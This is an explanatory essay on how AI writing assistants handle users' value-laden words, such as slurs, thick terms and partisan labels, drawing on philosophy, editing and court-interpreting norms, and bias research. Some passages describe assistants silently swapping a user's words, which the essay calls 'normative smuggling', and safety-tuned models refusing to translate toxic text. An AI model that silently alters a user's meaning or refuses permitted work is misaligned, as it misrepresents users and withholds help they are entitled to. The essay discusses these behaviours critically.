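# When a writing assistant should keep, flag or replace a user's value-laden words

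## What counts as value-laden wording, and what an assistant can do with it

People use AI writing assistants to correct, rewrite, translate and draft text, much of which takes sides. Value-laden wording expresses approval, disapproval or a position in a dispute, either alone ("disgraceful") or together with a description ("slumlord"). An assistant can keep such a word, comment on it or replace it. It often has to choose without instructions, because someone who asks for a spelling check seldom says how to handle value-laden words.

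Suppose a tenant pastes this into an assistant and asks for a proofread:

> Our slumlord stole our deposits. The council's so-called reform is a handout to developers, and evictions doubled last year.

The spelling and grammar are fine. An editor might still pause at five places, for different reasons.

"Slumlord" is a thick term, a word that both describes and judges. It describes someone who lets out housing in bad repair and blames him for it. Saying that a landlord "stole" a deposit also blames him, but it accuses him of an act that the law defines. Theft generally requires dishonesty, so a landlord who keeps a deposit because he honestly believes the tenants damaged the flat may owe them the money without being a thief.

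The tenant adds "so-called" to use the council's word "reform" without accepting its suggestion that the measure is an improvement. Scare quotes have the same effect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the philosopher R. M. Hare cited scare quotes and tone of voice as ways to use a value-laden word without its usual judgement. An assistant that deletes "so-called" as padding therefore makes the tenant call the measure a reform.

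"Handout" is a policy label that the developers would probably replace with "incentive", and each label frames the issue before any argument starts. In *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles*, Chen, Stein and colleagues (2021) say that changing the frame usually requires rewriting whole sentences, but that changing one term can be enough. They suggest that "undocumented worker" may start a discussion about the economics of hiring, while "illegal aliens" may start one about crime and deportation. They give this as an illustration and did not measure the effect.

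"Doubled" carries no judgement, though it may be the most damaging word in the letter. A landlord and a tenant who accept the same court records have to agree on whether it is accurate.

None of these devices belongs to one side of politics. A landlord could write: "Our freeloading tenants wrecked the flat. The council's so-called protections are a handout to people who won't pay, and arrears doubled last year."

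### Paired labels and slurs

In long-running disputes, each side often has its own name for the same thing. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, describe such labels as sharing a denotation (what they refer to) but differing in connotation (the attitude they convey). Their other examples include "estate tax" and "death tax", and "progressives" and "radicals" for the left wing of the Democratic Party.

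They also measured how much the two aspects mix. They trained word embeddings, which place words from similar contexts close together, on US congressional speeches from 1981 to 2011. For strongly partisan words, about 76% of the ten nearest neighbours came from the same party's vocabulary. In a second model, which they trained to keep the policy topic and discard the party, the figure was 59%. Party is a crude stand-in for connotation, and these embeddings are far simpler than a current language model, but the result is a reason to doubt that the nearest synonym of a partisan word will be neutral.

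Official usage is not a neutral guide either, because an assistant that followed it would have switched sides when the administration changed. In 2021 the heads of two US immigration agencies told staff to write "undocumented noncitizen" instead of "illegal alien", as KQED reported in *Immigration Agencies Ordered Not to Use Term 'Illegal Alien'*. In January 2025 the acting director of one of them, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), restored "alien". Immigration advocates find the word offensive, and restrictionists answer that it is the term in the Immigration and Nationality Act (Axios, 2025). That March a further memo told ICE officials to write "illegal alien" instead of "undocumented alien", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration resumes using the word alien to describe noncitizens*.

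"Pro-life" is the name the movement chose for itself, while "anti-abortion" describes it by what it opposes. "Pro-choice" and "pro-abortion" differ in a similar way. An assistant that changes "pro-life" in a campaigner's leaflet is replacing the name the campaigner's own movement chose.

Slurs derogate people for belonging to a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* distinguishes slurring from insulting because a slur derogates even when nobody takes offence. Many slurs have an obvious neutral counterpart, such as "German" for "kraut", that an assistant can substitute. But where members of the group have reclaimed the word to express pride or camaraderie among themselves, the neutral counterpart loses what the writer meant.

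Even members of a group can find it hard to tell whether a particular use of a slur is reclaimed. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. They asked 21 people from the communities concerned (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women) how each post used the word and whether they would report it as hate speech. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators were few and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not apply to other groups.

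In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then ran the same posts through eight AI systems, four of them built for content moderation. None reliably agreed with the community's judgement. Explicit definitions in the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the best. Moderating a stranger's post is also a different job from editing a user's draft. An editing assistant usually has more text to go on, though it still rarely knows who the writer is.

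### Thick concepts and persuasive definitions

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for notions such as treachery, brutality and courage. He described these concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Calling an act treacherous gives a reason against it, but the word applies only if someone has betrayed a trust. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, express a judgment with little or no description. "Murder" expresses a thick concept, and "killing" is a plainer description.

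Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick term can be separated from the judgement. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to neutralise a thick term, that is, replace it with a word meant to carry no judgement. Hare thought the two could be separated. Someone who rejects the contempt in "kraut" can say "German" and refer to the same people. Hare admitted that ordinary thick terms rarely have an existing neutral equivalent, but thought that one was always possible.

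John McDowell argued against this. He thought an outsider could not predict what insiders will call "chaste" next without grasping, at least in imagination, what they admire. If the word were a neutral description with a tag of approval attached, an outsider who saw no point in the insiders' sexual morality could learn the description, ignore the tag, and still apply the word correctly to new cases. If McDowell is right, no neutral description picks out exactly the same cases as the thick term.

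Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who defend separability, reply that a just distribution is one that is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, with the word "just" not specifying which features. The description and the evaluation are then distinct parts, but nobody can apply the word without making evaluations of their own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* presents the debate, McDowell's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that such words have exact neutral equivalents, but doesn't prove that the two parts are inseparable.

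An editor may struggle to find a neutral replacement that keeps the meaning of a value-laden word. Replacing "slumlord" with "landlord" removes the complaint about the building. "A landlord whose properties are in disrepair" keeps more of the complaint, but also describes an owner who has run out of money and is doing his best. Adding "neglectful" or "exploitative" gets closer to what the tenant meant because it restores the judgement. Replacing "freeloader" with "person who receives benefits" also changes the meaning, since even those who use the word wouldn't apply it to many people who receive benefits.

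A second dispute is about whether the judgement is part of a word's meaning or only of its usual use, and the answer partly determines whether a thick term can be false. One observation from that debate is that the judgement can change direction with context. "Frugal" is normally praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is hospitality, and a fixed list of loaded words would miss that. Another is that people who reject the outlook behind a word tend to avoid it even in denials, questions and conditionals. Someone who sees no virtue in sexual restraint is reluctant to say even that a person is *not* chaste. Hedging is therefore a poor way to neutralise a label, since a reader who objects to "illegal alien" will also object to "possible illegal alien".

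Writers can also keep a value-laden word and change what it covers. Charles Stevenson called this a "persuasive definition" in 1938. In his example, quoted in ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture, citing a thin education and few literary references. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has deeper culture than many better-educated people. Both use "culture" as praise, but the second speaker redefines it so that it applies to the friend.

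Stevenson found persuasion only in the second speaker's definition. ICAR objects that the first speaker also sets the boundary of a vague word, placing it so that the friend falls outside. The objection seems right, and it means dictionary definitions are less neutral than they look. If an assistant tells the tenant that a "reform" is any change to the rules, it sides with the council on whether the word needs "so-called" in front of it. Arguments over what counts as "genocide" or "violence" often have the same structure, with much more at stake.

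### What the task allows

How much say an assistant has over such words depends on what the user has already decided.

| Task | What the user has settled | What is left to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Every word | Spelling, punctuation and grammar |
| Rewriting | The content, and the kind of change wanted | Wording, within that kind of change |
| Translation | The meaning and force of the original | Every word in the new language |
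| Summary | The text to be shortened | Which points survive, and whether to repeat, attribute or drop loaded words |
| Drafting from notes | The main points, and any loaded words in the notes | Most of the wording |
| Autocomplete | The words so far | The next few words, which the user can refuse |

The scope of a request is the kinds of change the user asked for. Proofreading has a narrow scope that includes spelling mistakes but not word choices such as "slumlord". The scope of a rewriting request is easy to misread. A tenant who asks for a more formal letter has not asked for a more neutral one. The assistant has a reason to change "stole", but it can use "misappropriated", which is more formal and accuses the landlord just as much.

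Translation replaces every word, and thick terms seldom match exactly across languages. French has *marchand de sommeil*, literally a "sleep merchant", for a landlord who profits from unfit housing. A translator who calls such a landlord a *propriétaire* ("owner") removes the judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. Autocomplete suggests a word before the user has chosen one. If a tenant has typed only "Our" and the assistant offers "landlord", the tenant has not yet made a choice for the assistant to respect.

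### Five responses

In the earlier example, the assistant can keep "stole" and return the letter. This is deference only if the assistant would have chosen another word; if it sees nothing wrong with "stole", it is just proofreading.

The assistant can keep the word and flag it, which means commenting on it outside the text. It might tell a tenant, "'Stole' accuses your landlord of a crime. If he disputes the deductions, 'has not returned' would be safer." The tenant still has the original letter and can ignore the note.

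The assistant can replace the word openly, putting "has not returned" into the letter and pointing out the change. The tenant can change it back, but may not bother if they are in a hurry. The assistant can also replace the word silently. The tenant then finds out only by comparing the two versions, and may sign a letter with a weaker accusation than they intended. Silent changes can also make the wording harsher, such as by turning a cautious tenant's "landlord" into "slumlord".

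*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the name "normative smuggling" for cases where a model settles a contested term by its own criteria instead of the user's and presents the result as neutral. The paper is a taxonomy of risks with examples from content moderation and hiring, and it includes no experiment on editing. But the description fits a silent word swap well, because the user gets a clean copy that looks as if it had only been corrected.

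Lastly, an assistant can refuse the whole task, or refuse one word and do the rest. For example, it might correct a leaflet but not add a slur that the user asks for. Refusing to help with the tenant's letter would be absurd.

### The user's voice and the assistant's voice

Text that a user will present as their own is in the user's voice. The letter will go out under the tenant's name, so the council will read "slumlord" as the tenant's opinion. If the tenant asks the assistant, "Is my landlord a slumlord?", the answer is in the assistant's voice, and the assistant is responsible for its wording. It can consistently leave "slumlord" in the letter and decline to call the landlord one itself.

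A flag is in the assistant's voice, so its wording needs as much care as the rest of the assistant's writing. Telling the user that "illegal alien" is dehumanising, or that it is simply the correct legal term, takes a side in the dispute. The assistant can instead note that some readers find the phrase offensive and that "alien" appears in the statute, so the user has both facts to act on.

A summary can either adopt the value-laden words in its source or attribute them. If a council officer asks for a summary of the tenant's letter, "the slumlord kept the deposits" presents the tenant's judgement as the assistant's own. "The tenant calls the landlord a slumlord and accuses him of stealing the deposits" reports the judgement without endorsing it and keeps the strength of the complaint. If the tenant wants a two-line version to post online, the summary is in the tenant's voice and needs no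 attribution.

The operator, the business or institution that deploys the assistant, may also have rules on wording. A newspaper may require "anti-abortion" in its news pages, and a campaign group may require "pro-life" in everything it prints. An assistant at ICE that followed the agency's rules would have had to write "noncitizen" in 2024 and "alien" in 2025.

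## The case for keeping the user's words

The main argument for deference is that the writer is responsible for the text. The tenant signs the letter, so the tenant has to reply if the landlord threatens to sue over "stole" or a councillor asks what "slumlord" means. If the assistant had replaced "stole" with "has not returned", the tenant might instead have to explain why the letter never mentioned theft.

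Often a value-laden word expresses the user's whole opinion, so replacing the word removes the opinion. Suppose an assistant changes "The council's so-called reform is a handout to developers" to "The council's reform includes payments to developers". The council itself could agree with the second sentence, because it no longer criticizes the reform. Replacing "handout" would take just as much from a landlord's complaint that new tenant protections are "a handout to people who won't pay".

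The US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Robert Cohen had worn a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" in a Los Angeles courthouse, and a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for offensive conduct. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Harlan wrote for the Court that people often choose words "as much for their emotive as their cognitive force", and that the emotion may be the more important part of the message. He added that a government could not forbid particular words without a substantial risk of suppressing ideas. Cohen would have avoided jail if his jacket had read "I oppose conscription", but he would have expressed much less.

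Harlan's point about meaning applies no matter who removes the word, even though the ruling restrains governments, a software company doesn't violate the Constitution by editing a letter, and the tenant can put the word back.

An unrequested replacement can also misrepresent the user. If the assistant changes "pro-life" to "anti-abortion" in the campaigner's leaflet, readers will think the campaigner chose the term. The opposite change in an abortion clinic's leaflet would misrepresent the clinic in the same way.

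Some evidence suggests that writers care who supplied the words. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write replies in online mental health peer support. Participants felt more ownership when they had written more of the final text. One felt most secure writing a reply first and then using the tool to strengthen it. Two others felt they were cleaning up the system's text. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers felt less ownership with AI help than without it, even though suggestions entered the draft only at the writers' request. Both findings are about how writers felt, and neither separates value-laden words from other words.

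Keeping the user's words also helps readers. A housing officer with forty complaints can use their tone to guess which tenants are annoyed and which are desperate. That is harder if an assistant has put every letter into the same restrained prose, and researchers have measured a loss of emotional signals in polished text. Strong language is an unreliable guide, since some people will write "slumlord" over a dripping tap, but an officer who can see that the complaint is about a tap can discount the word.

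### OpenAI's argument about adjudicating morality

The company that makes an assistant has a further reason to defer. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to settle conflicts between them. It wants them to do so even in cases where some people would dislike the result.

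OpenAI gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

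The argument is about whether to follow instructions, but it can be extended to single words because a request to proofread leaves word choice to the user. An assistant that removes "slumlord" as unfair but keeps "freeloader" as fair comment has overridden that request and taken a side on housing. It will do the same in every letter it corrects, whereas a human editor with the same prejudice would affect only a few hundred manuscripts.

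OpenAI can't avoid moral judgement altogether, and it doesn't claim to. The post describes what counts as "helpful and safe" as the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". The company sets hard rules against contributing to catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and violations of law, and it makes truthfulness a default that only an explicit instruction can override. Deferring to users is therefore also a moral choice. But the argument does support the narrower claim that a company that defers makes one general choice and leaves the particular words to its users, instead of ruling on each word as it would have to if it neutralised them. That seems a good reason to defer on political labels, though it is a weaker one for slurs, where a ruling is easier to defend.

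The argument still holds after a large rewrite of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

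### What copyeditors may change

Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024) requires human editors to keep to the agreed scope and maintain a consistent voice, tone and register "without altering the intended meaning". When they edit for style, they should change only what is required. Proofreaders should not change style unless authorised.

*The Copyeditor's Handbook*, by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz, has similar rules. *Copyediting Commandments*, a blog post, lists four of them from the 2019 edition. One forbids copyeditors to change the author's meaning inadvertently. Another forbids them to introduce an error into a correct text, and adds that making a wrong change is worse than missing a needed one. By that standard, wrongly removing "slumlord" is worse than wrongly leaving it in. Einsohn realised how easily an editor can misread an author when other people edited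 her own book, according to Editors' Forum's *Amy Einsohn and the Making of The Copyeditor's Handbook*. To avoid such misreadings, the editors of the literary magazine The Cincinnati Review check whether an apparent tic is deliberate before they change it, according to its *Our Copyediting Philosophy*.

But Editors Canada also asks editors to question some wording. Where appropriate, copy editors should point out wording that readers may find harmful or disrespectful, and stylistic editors should also suggest alternatives. Another standard says editors should identify potentially biased or offensive material and "either remove, amend, flag or document" it, but doesn't explain how to choose among the four. Editors should also resolve or flag possible defamation, which might well apply to "stole". Someone who wanted assistants to neutralise loaded words could cite the same document.

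Editors can have this much power because they negotiate with the author. They agree with the author on the scope of the edit and how to mark changes, and they propose or negotiate the significant ones. An author who finds "slumlord" struck out can write "stet" (let it stand) in the margin. An assistant often gets one message and returns a clean copy with no changes marked, which the user may send a minute later, so it should be more cautious than an editor about changing words. An assistant that marks each change and waits for approval has less need for this caution.

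Editors also work for publishers. Center for Engaged Learning's *How the Sausage Gets Made* describes them as protecting the author's voice while giving priority to the publisher's standards. The comparison with copyediting is much closer for a reporter using a newspaper's own assistant than for a tenant writing to the council, who has no publisher.

### What court interpreters may change

Court interpreters have less freedom. The California Rules of Court require them to interpret "without embellishing, omitting, or editing". The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) forbids them to change the register (the level of language) to make a statement easier to understand or "more socially acceptable". If a lawyer says "Tell the jury", the interpreter does not add "please". If a witness swears, the interpreter keeps the obscenity,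 using whatever expression would get the same response from listeners in the other language, because a word-for-word version might be meaningless or laughable.

These rules exist because the judge and jury rely on the interpreted version to decide whether a witness is credible. The Judicial Council also warns that near-synonyms can have different effects. It cites a study in which people who had seen a car accident tended to estimate higher speeds when the question used "smashed", and recalled broken glass that had not been there.

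Other American courts have similar rules. The Alaska Court System's *Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* extends the duty to obscene and incoherent statements. The federal standards, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics*, also bar interpreters from giving personal opinions to the people they interpret for. Under the Nevada courts' *COPC Commentary 2025*, however, a court may allow exceptions in unusual situations to ensure effective communication.

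The comparison with a court interpreter works best for translation. A tenant who writes a letter in Spanish and needs it in English may, like a witness, be unable to check the result. Some models fall short of the interpreter's standard by refusing to translate. A court interpreter who refused to translate a threat would keep the court from learning of it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-tuned models sometimes declined to translate toxic text, and that a model fine-tuned for translation refused less often. The work used Llama 3, so current models may behave differently.

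The comparison with court interpreters fails for rewriting, because interpreters may not improve the text and most people who paste a letter into an assistant want it improved. Under *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.380*, interpreters must refuse to alter statements on the record even if a court officer asks them to. An assistant that followed this rule would have to refuse a tenant who wanted a calmer letter. Testimony becomes evidence as soon as the witness gives it, but the tenant can keep revising the letter until it is sent. The assistant should keep "slumlord" in the draft because the tenant decides what the letter says, and for the same reason it should remove the word if the tenant asks.

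### Three objections

One objection is that users may not know how others will read a word. Someone writing in a second language might take "coloured people" from an old textbook without knowing that it will offend. If the assistant keeps the phrase without comment, it is respecting a choice the user didn't knowingly make.

Defenders of deference can reply that this is a reason to tell the user, who can then decide. OpenAI takes this position in the October Model Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says a model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The defenders' reply works as an argument against silent replacement, but it implies that silently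 keeping the word is sometimes wrong too. The assistant also can't comment on everything. Einsohn also learned from being edited that queries take an author a lot of time and often turn out not to matter much.

The objection that some words injure third parties is harder to answer. A slur hurts the people it refers to, and a false accusation of theft hurts the landlord. The tenant's right to decide what the letter says does not include a right to harm them. The usual reply is that the writer is responsible for the word and the assistant has only left it in place. That is a fair defence of keeping "slumlord" or "freeloader", which criticise someone's behaviour and which the target can dispute, but a poor defence of polishing a leaflet full of slurs.

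Harlan still left in place the rule that governments may ban "fighting words", meaning personal abuse likely to provoke a violent reaction from the person who hears it. He worried that officials had no principled way to tell one offensive word from another, since "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric". A company can take this worry seriously and still make a short list of exceptions. Slurs are the obvious candidates, but banning them in every context would go too far. A tenant reporting what a neighbour shouted at them may need to quote the slur in full, and softening it would weaken the complaint.

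The last objection is that a company whose assistant works on millions of texts has some influence over public language and can't disclaim all responsibility by pointing to the individual user. This is true, but replacing words at that scale is a much bigger intervention than leaving them alone, which passes on whatever mixture of terms users wrote. If an assistant changed "illegal alien" to "undocumented immigrant" in every letter to a legislator, it would remove one side's vocabulary from the legislator's mail, and the opposite change would remove the other side's.

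This answer covers only the words that users supplied. When an assistant drafts a letter from notes or suggests the next word, the company's product supplies the language, and "the user chose it" is a weak excuse if the user only pressed the Tab key. If the tenant wrote "landlord" in the notes and the assistant writes "slumlord" in the draft, the company shares responsibility for the insult, even if the tenant signs the letter.

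## The case for replacing loaded words with neutral ones

A tenant writes to the council to get deposits back and calls the landlord a "slumlord". A councillor who has never met the landlord may think the tenant is exaggerating and discount the rest of the letter, including the figure on evictions. If so, an assistant that kept the word out of respect for the tenant's wording has hurt the tenant's chances. A landlord who writes "freeloaders" runs the same risk with a councillor who rents.

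Some words demean people who had no say in what was written. A writer who uses a slur in a complaint can usually make the same complaint without it. Google Docs' suggestions for more inclusive wording are based on a similar concern.

### Do milder words win over readers?

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether milder words help with hostile readers. They had OpenAI's o3-mini soften the charged words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. For example, an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism" of it. Then 176 Republicans read the ten headlines, each in either the original or the softened version.

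Readers trusted the softened headlines only 0.05 points more on a seven-point scale, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and were no more open to the articles' point of view. A separate group of conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the softened ones slightly less biased (59 against 63 out of 100). People can notice the change when they compare the versions, but the council will see only one version of the tenant's letter.

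In a second experiment, the model could rephrase the whole headline in a style meant to suit conservatives. Trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals. But the new version of the civil rights headline no longer called Trump's order a license to discriminate, and instead described it as "viewed as permitting discrimination", without identifying who viewed it that way. When conservative raters compared the reframed headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, against 24% for the word swaps. The same treatment would make the tenant's letter much weaker by turning the accusation into "our landlord is viewed as having kept our deposits".

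Both experiments tested liberal headlines on partisan readers, so they don't show how undecided readers would react. They do give a reason to distrust an assistant's own advice about replacing loaded words. Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, play the Republican readers, and all six predicted that the word swaps would work.

### Where a neutral register is part of the job

The argument for replacing loaded words is much stronger for texts that are supposed to be neutral. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should prefer nonjudgmental language and avoid stating opinions or seriously contested claims as facts. An article may still report that tenants called someone a slumlord. Editors should also avoid presenting plain facts as opinions.

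News organisations have similar rules. The Associated Press, an American news agency, tells its journalists to describe what happened rather than call a particular group or attack "terrorist", unless they are quoting someone or attributing the word. John Simpson of the BBC has defended its similar practice, arguing that "terrorist" expresses moral disapproval and that the BBC should not tell its audience whom to condemn. He points out that during the Second World War the BBC called the Nazis "the enemy" and not "evil".

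Official reports need neutral words to appear impartial. If a housing officer's report on a tenant's complaint calls the landlord a slumlord, the landlord will reasonably conclude that the officer decided the case before hearing it. Questionnaires need neutral words because a loaded one could change the answers. Wording has this effect on language models, at least. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that replacing a contested term with the other side's term moved models' stated positions towards that side, and sometimes reversed which side they supported. The paper adds that the paired terms can carry different assumptions, so the models may have been reacting to more than tone.

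In all these jobs the writer or employer has already chosen a neutral register, so an assistant that replaces loaded words with neutral ones is doing what they asked. For the same reason, Anthropic's guidance that its Claude models should prefer neutral terminology is easy to defend when Claude speaks for itself. The tenant's letter is different because nobody expects a complaint to be impartial.

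### Systems trained on Wikipedia's edits

Researchers were building tools to neutralise biased text automatically before chatbots were common. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, trained theirs on corrections by Wikipedia's editors. They collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor had cited the neutrality policy. They discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence, rewrote more than half the words, or fixed spelling or grammar. They then paired each old sentence with its new version, which gave about 180,000 pairs. In one pair, the editor had changed the description of a video game's gameplay from "pilfered from" another game to "based on" it.

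They trained and tested their systems only on pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. One of the two systems works in two steps. A detector first gives each word a probability *p* that it is biased:

*p* = σ(*b*·*W*₁ + *e*·*W*₂ + *c*)

Here *b* is a list of numbers that BERT, an early language model, produces to represent the word in its context. The term *e* comes from word lists, such as lists of hedges and of verbs like "exposed" that imply that a claim is true. Training sets the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constant *c*, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

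A second network then writes the new sentence. It holds its own representation *h* of each word, which the detector adjusts:

*h*′ = *h* + *p*·*v*

The vector *v*, also learned in training, signals the network to edit. When *p* is near 0, *h* barely changes and the network tends to copy the word, but it tends to replace or delete the word as *p* nears 1. A person can also choose which word to edit by setting *p* by hand. When the researchers picked "massacre" in a sentence about killings in the Lapa district, the system replaced it with "incident".

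On 1,000 test sentences, the system's output matched the Wikipedia editor's exactly 46% of the time. Deleting the most suspicious word matched 38% of the time, so the rewriting step added fairly little. The detector picked the word that the editor had changed in 76% of sentences, while crowdworkers picked it in 54%. Exact matching is a strict test, because many of the edits that didn't match were also neutral.

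The system learned what counts as bias in an encyclopedia. The researchers also tried it on Donald Trump's campaign speeches, where it deleted "amazing" from "amazing Americans". That would be a good edit to a Wikipedia article, but a politician giving a speech intends the praise.

These methods are now mostly of historical interest, though some tools still use them. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a news-writing tool with a "Neutralise Bias" button that runs models trained on the same Wikipedia pairs. Its rewrites scored about 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to neutral reference sentences. High scores are easy to get on this measure because most of each sentence never changes. In Pryzant and colleagues' tests, unedited biased sentences scored 91 out of 100 on a comparable measure.

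Large language models can neutralise a text without special training, but they tend to change too much. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Wikipedia's neutrality policy and 200 biased sentences from Pryzant and colleagues' collection. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It changed about 14 words per sentence, not counting common words such as "the", while the editors changed about 4. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped, but it then missed more of the biased words.

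The 147 people who compared the results still chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. But they were judging encyclopedia sentences written by strangers. A tenant might be less pleased to find fourteen words changed in one sentence of their own letter.

GPT-4 and two other models were also poor at telling biased sentences from corrected ones. They were right 58% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. One sentence they got wrong said that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 objected to "hypocrite" as an opinion stated as fact, although the sentence only reported the advertisement's claim. Newer models probably do better, but an assistant that makes this mistake would censor quotations. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that marks the biased passage and gives a reason for each rewrite, so the user at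 least has a chance to spot such an error.

### Changing the tone of an argument

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that an assistant can soften someone's tone without changing their position. In October 2022 the researchers recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant.

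The assistant offered three alternatives to a message before the writer sent it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send an alternative, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

Partners of writers who received at least one suggestion rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. These partners also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect the views of opponents on gun laws in general, and about 6 points more willing in chats that ran to full length. The writers who used the assistant also became more willing to respect those views, though they didn't rate the conversation any better.

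The assistant changed people's views on gun laws no more than an ordinary chat did. When the researchers grouped the messages by topic, they found the same mix before and after rephrasing.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each message kept its stance. "I think we could perhaps look at limits on these rifles" is a weaker demand than "Ban these rifles", and the rephrased messages did contain more hedges. The sender's own opinion could easily stay the same after such a change, since people can answer a survey about gun laws the same way however they phrased a message. The benefits had also disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

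Tone and position may be harder to separate outside an experiment. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) links the release of ChatGPT to a modest fall in toxicity in political discussion on Reddit, but also to more polarised positions. Something other than rewording could explain this, because people also use ChatGPT to find arguments.

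Argyle and colleagues' result supports offering people a calmer version. It only weakly supports replacing words silently, because every writer in the experiment could refuse the suggestion, and they did so a third of the time.

### Whose word is the neutral one?

Critics of neutralising say that the "neutral" word often favours one side. News organisations often write "militant" to avoid "terrorist", but a Wikipedia editor removed "militants" to make a sentence neutral. The sentence, from Pryzant and colleagues' collection, originally said that "Jewish forces" overcame "Arab militants", and the editor changed "militants" to "forces".

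Even a request that sounds purely linguistic can favour one side. In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how language models choose between words such as "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman", and between "they", "she" and "he" for a named person. For each sentence, they calculated the gender-neutral word's share of the probability the model gave to all the options. They then compared the shares when the models were told to use "correct" or "natural" language with those when the models were told to sound progressive or conservative.

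When asked for "correct" or "natural" language, the models chose pronouns most like those they chose when asked to sound conservative. The results for job titles were mixed. But when the researchers replaced the political labels with attitudes, such as wanting "inclusive" language or following "traditional values", the results for "correct" and "natural" were closer to the conservative attitudes in almost every case, for both pronouns and job titles. The models are old (the newest was Llama 3.1) and were filling gaps in sentences, so the results may not apply to a current assistant that revises a letter. An assistant that always wrote "congressperson" would also be taking a side, since many conservatives object to the word.

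Other tests point in the opposite political direction. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that language models used more phrases typical of congressional Democrats, such as "gun violence", than phrases typical of congressional Republicans, such as "balanced budget". The paper acknowledges that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday speech. But if they are, a model could learn one side's vocabulary as the normal way to talk.

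Slurs seem the easiest words to justify replacing, except when the writer belongs to the group that has reclaimed them. In Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, agreement between the AI systems and community members ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. When the researchers told another moderation model, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language was allowed, it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and hateful posts.

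The audit tested moderation, but an assistant that replaces slurs also has to judge which uses are hostile. If it made the same mistakes, it would remove reclaimed words from the drafts of the people who reclaimed them, and Black writers would probably be affected most.

### Finding words that both sides accept

Defenders of neutralising can reply that some words are acceptable to both sides, even if others, such as "militant", are hard cases. Argyle and colleagues asked everyone in their study whether "gun laws" should be more or less strict, and people on both sides could answer without adopting the other side's vocabulary. Both sides of a housing dispute can likewise use "tenant" and "deposit".

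Researchers can test whether a particular word is neutral enough to use as a replacement. They could put it in a short news report about the dispute, show the report to people from each side, and ask them how biased the report is against their side and whether they would use the word themselves. Researchers need to average each side's answers separately, because a combined average would hide that one side likes the word and the other resents it. They could also count how often each side uses the word in its own writing. A word that both sides use at similar rates is a better candidate than one that is merely common.

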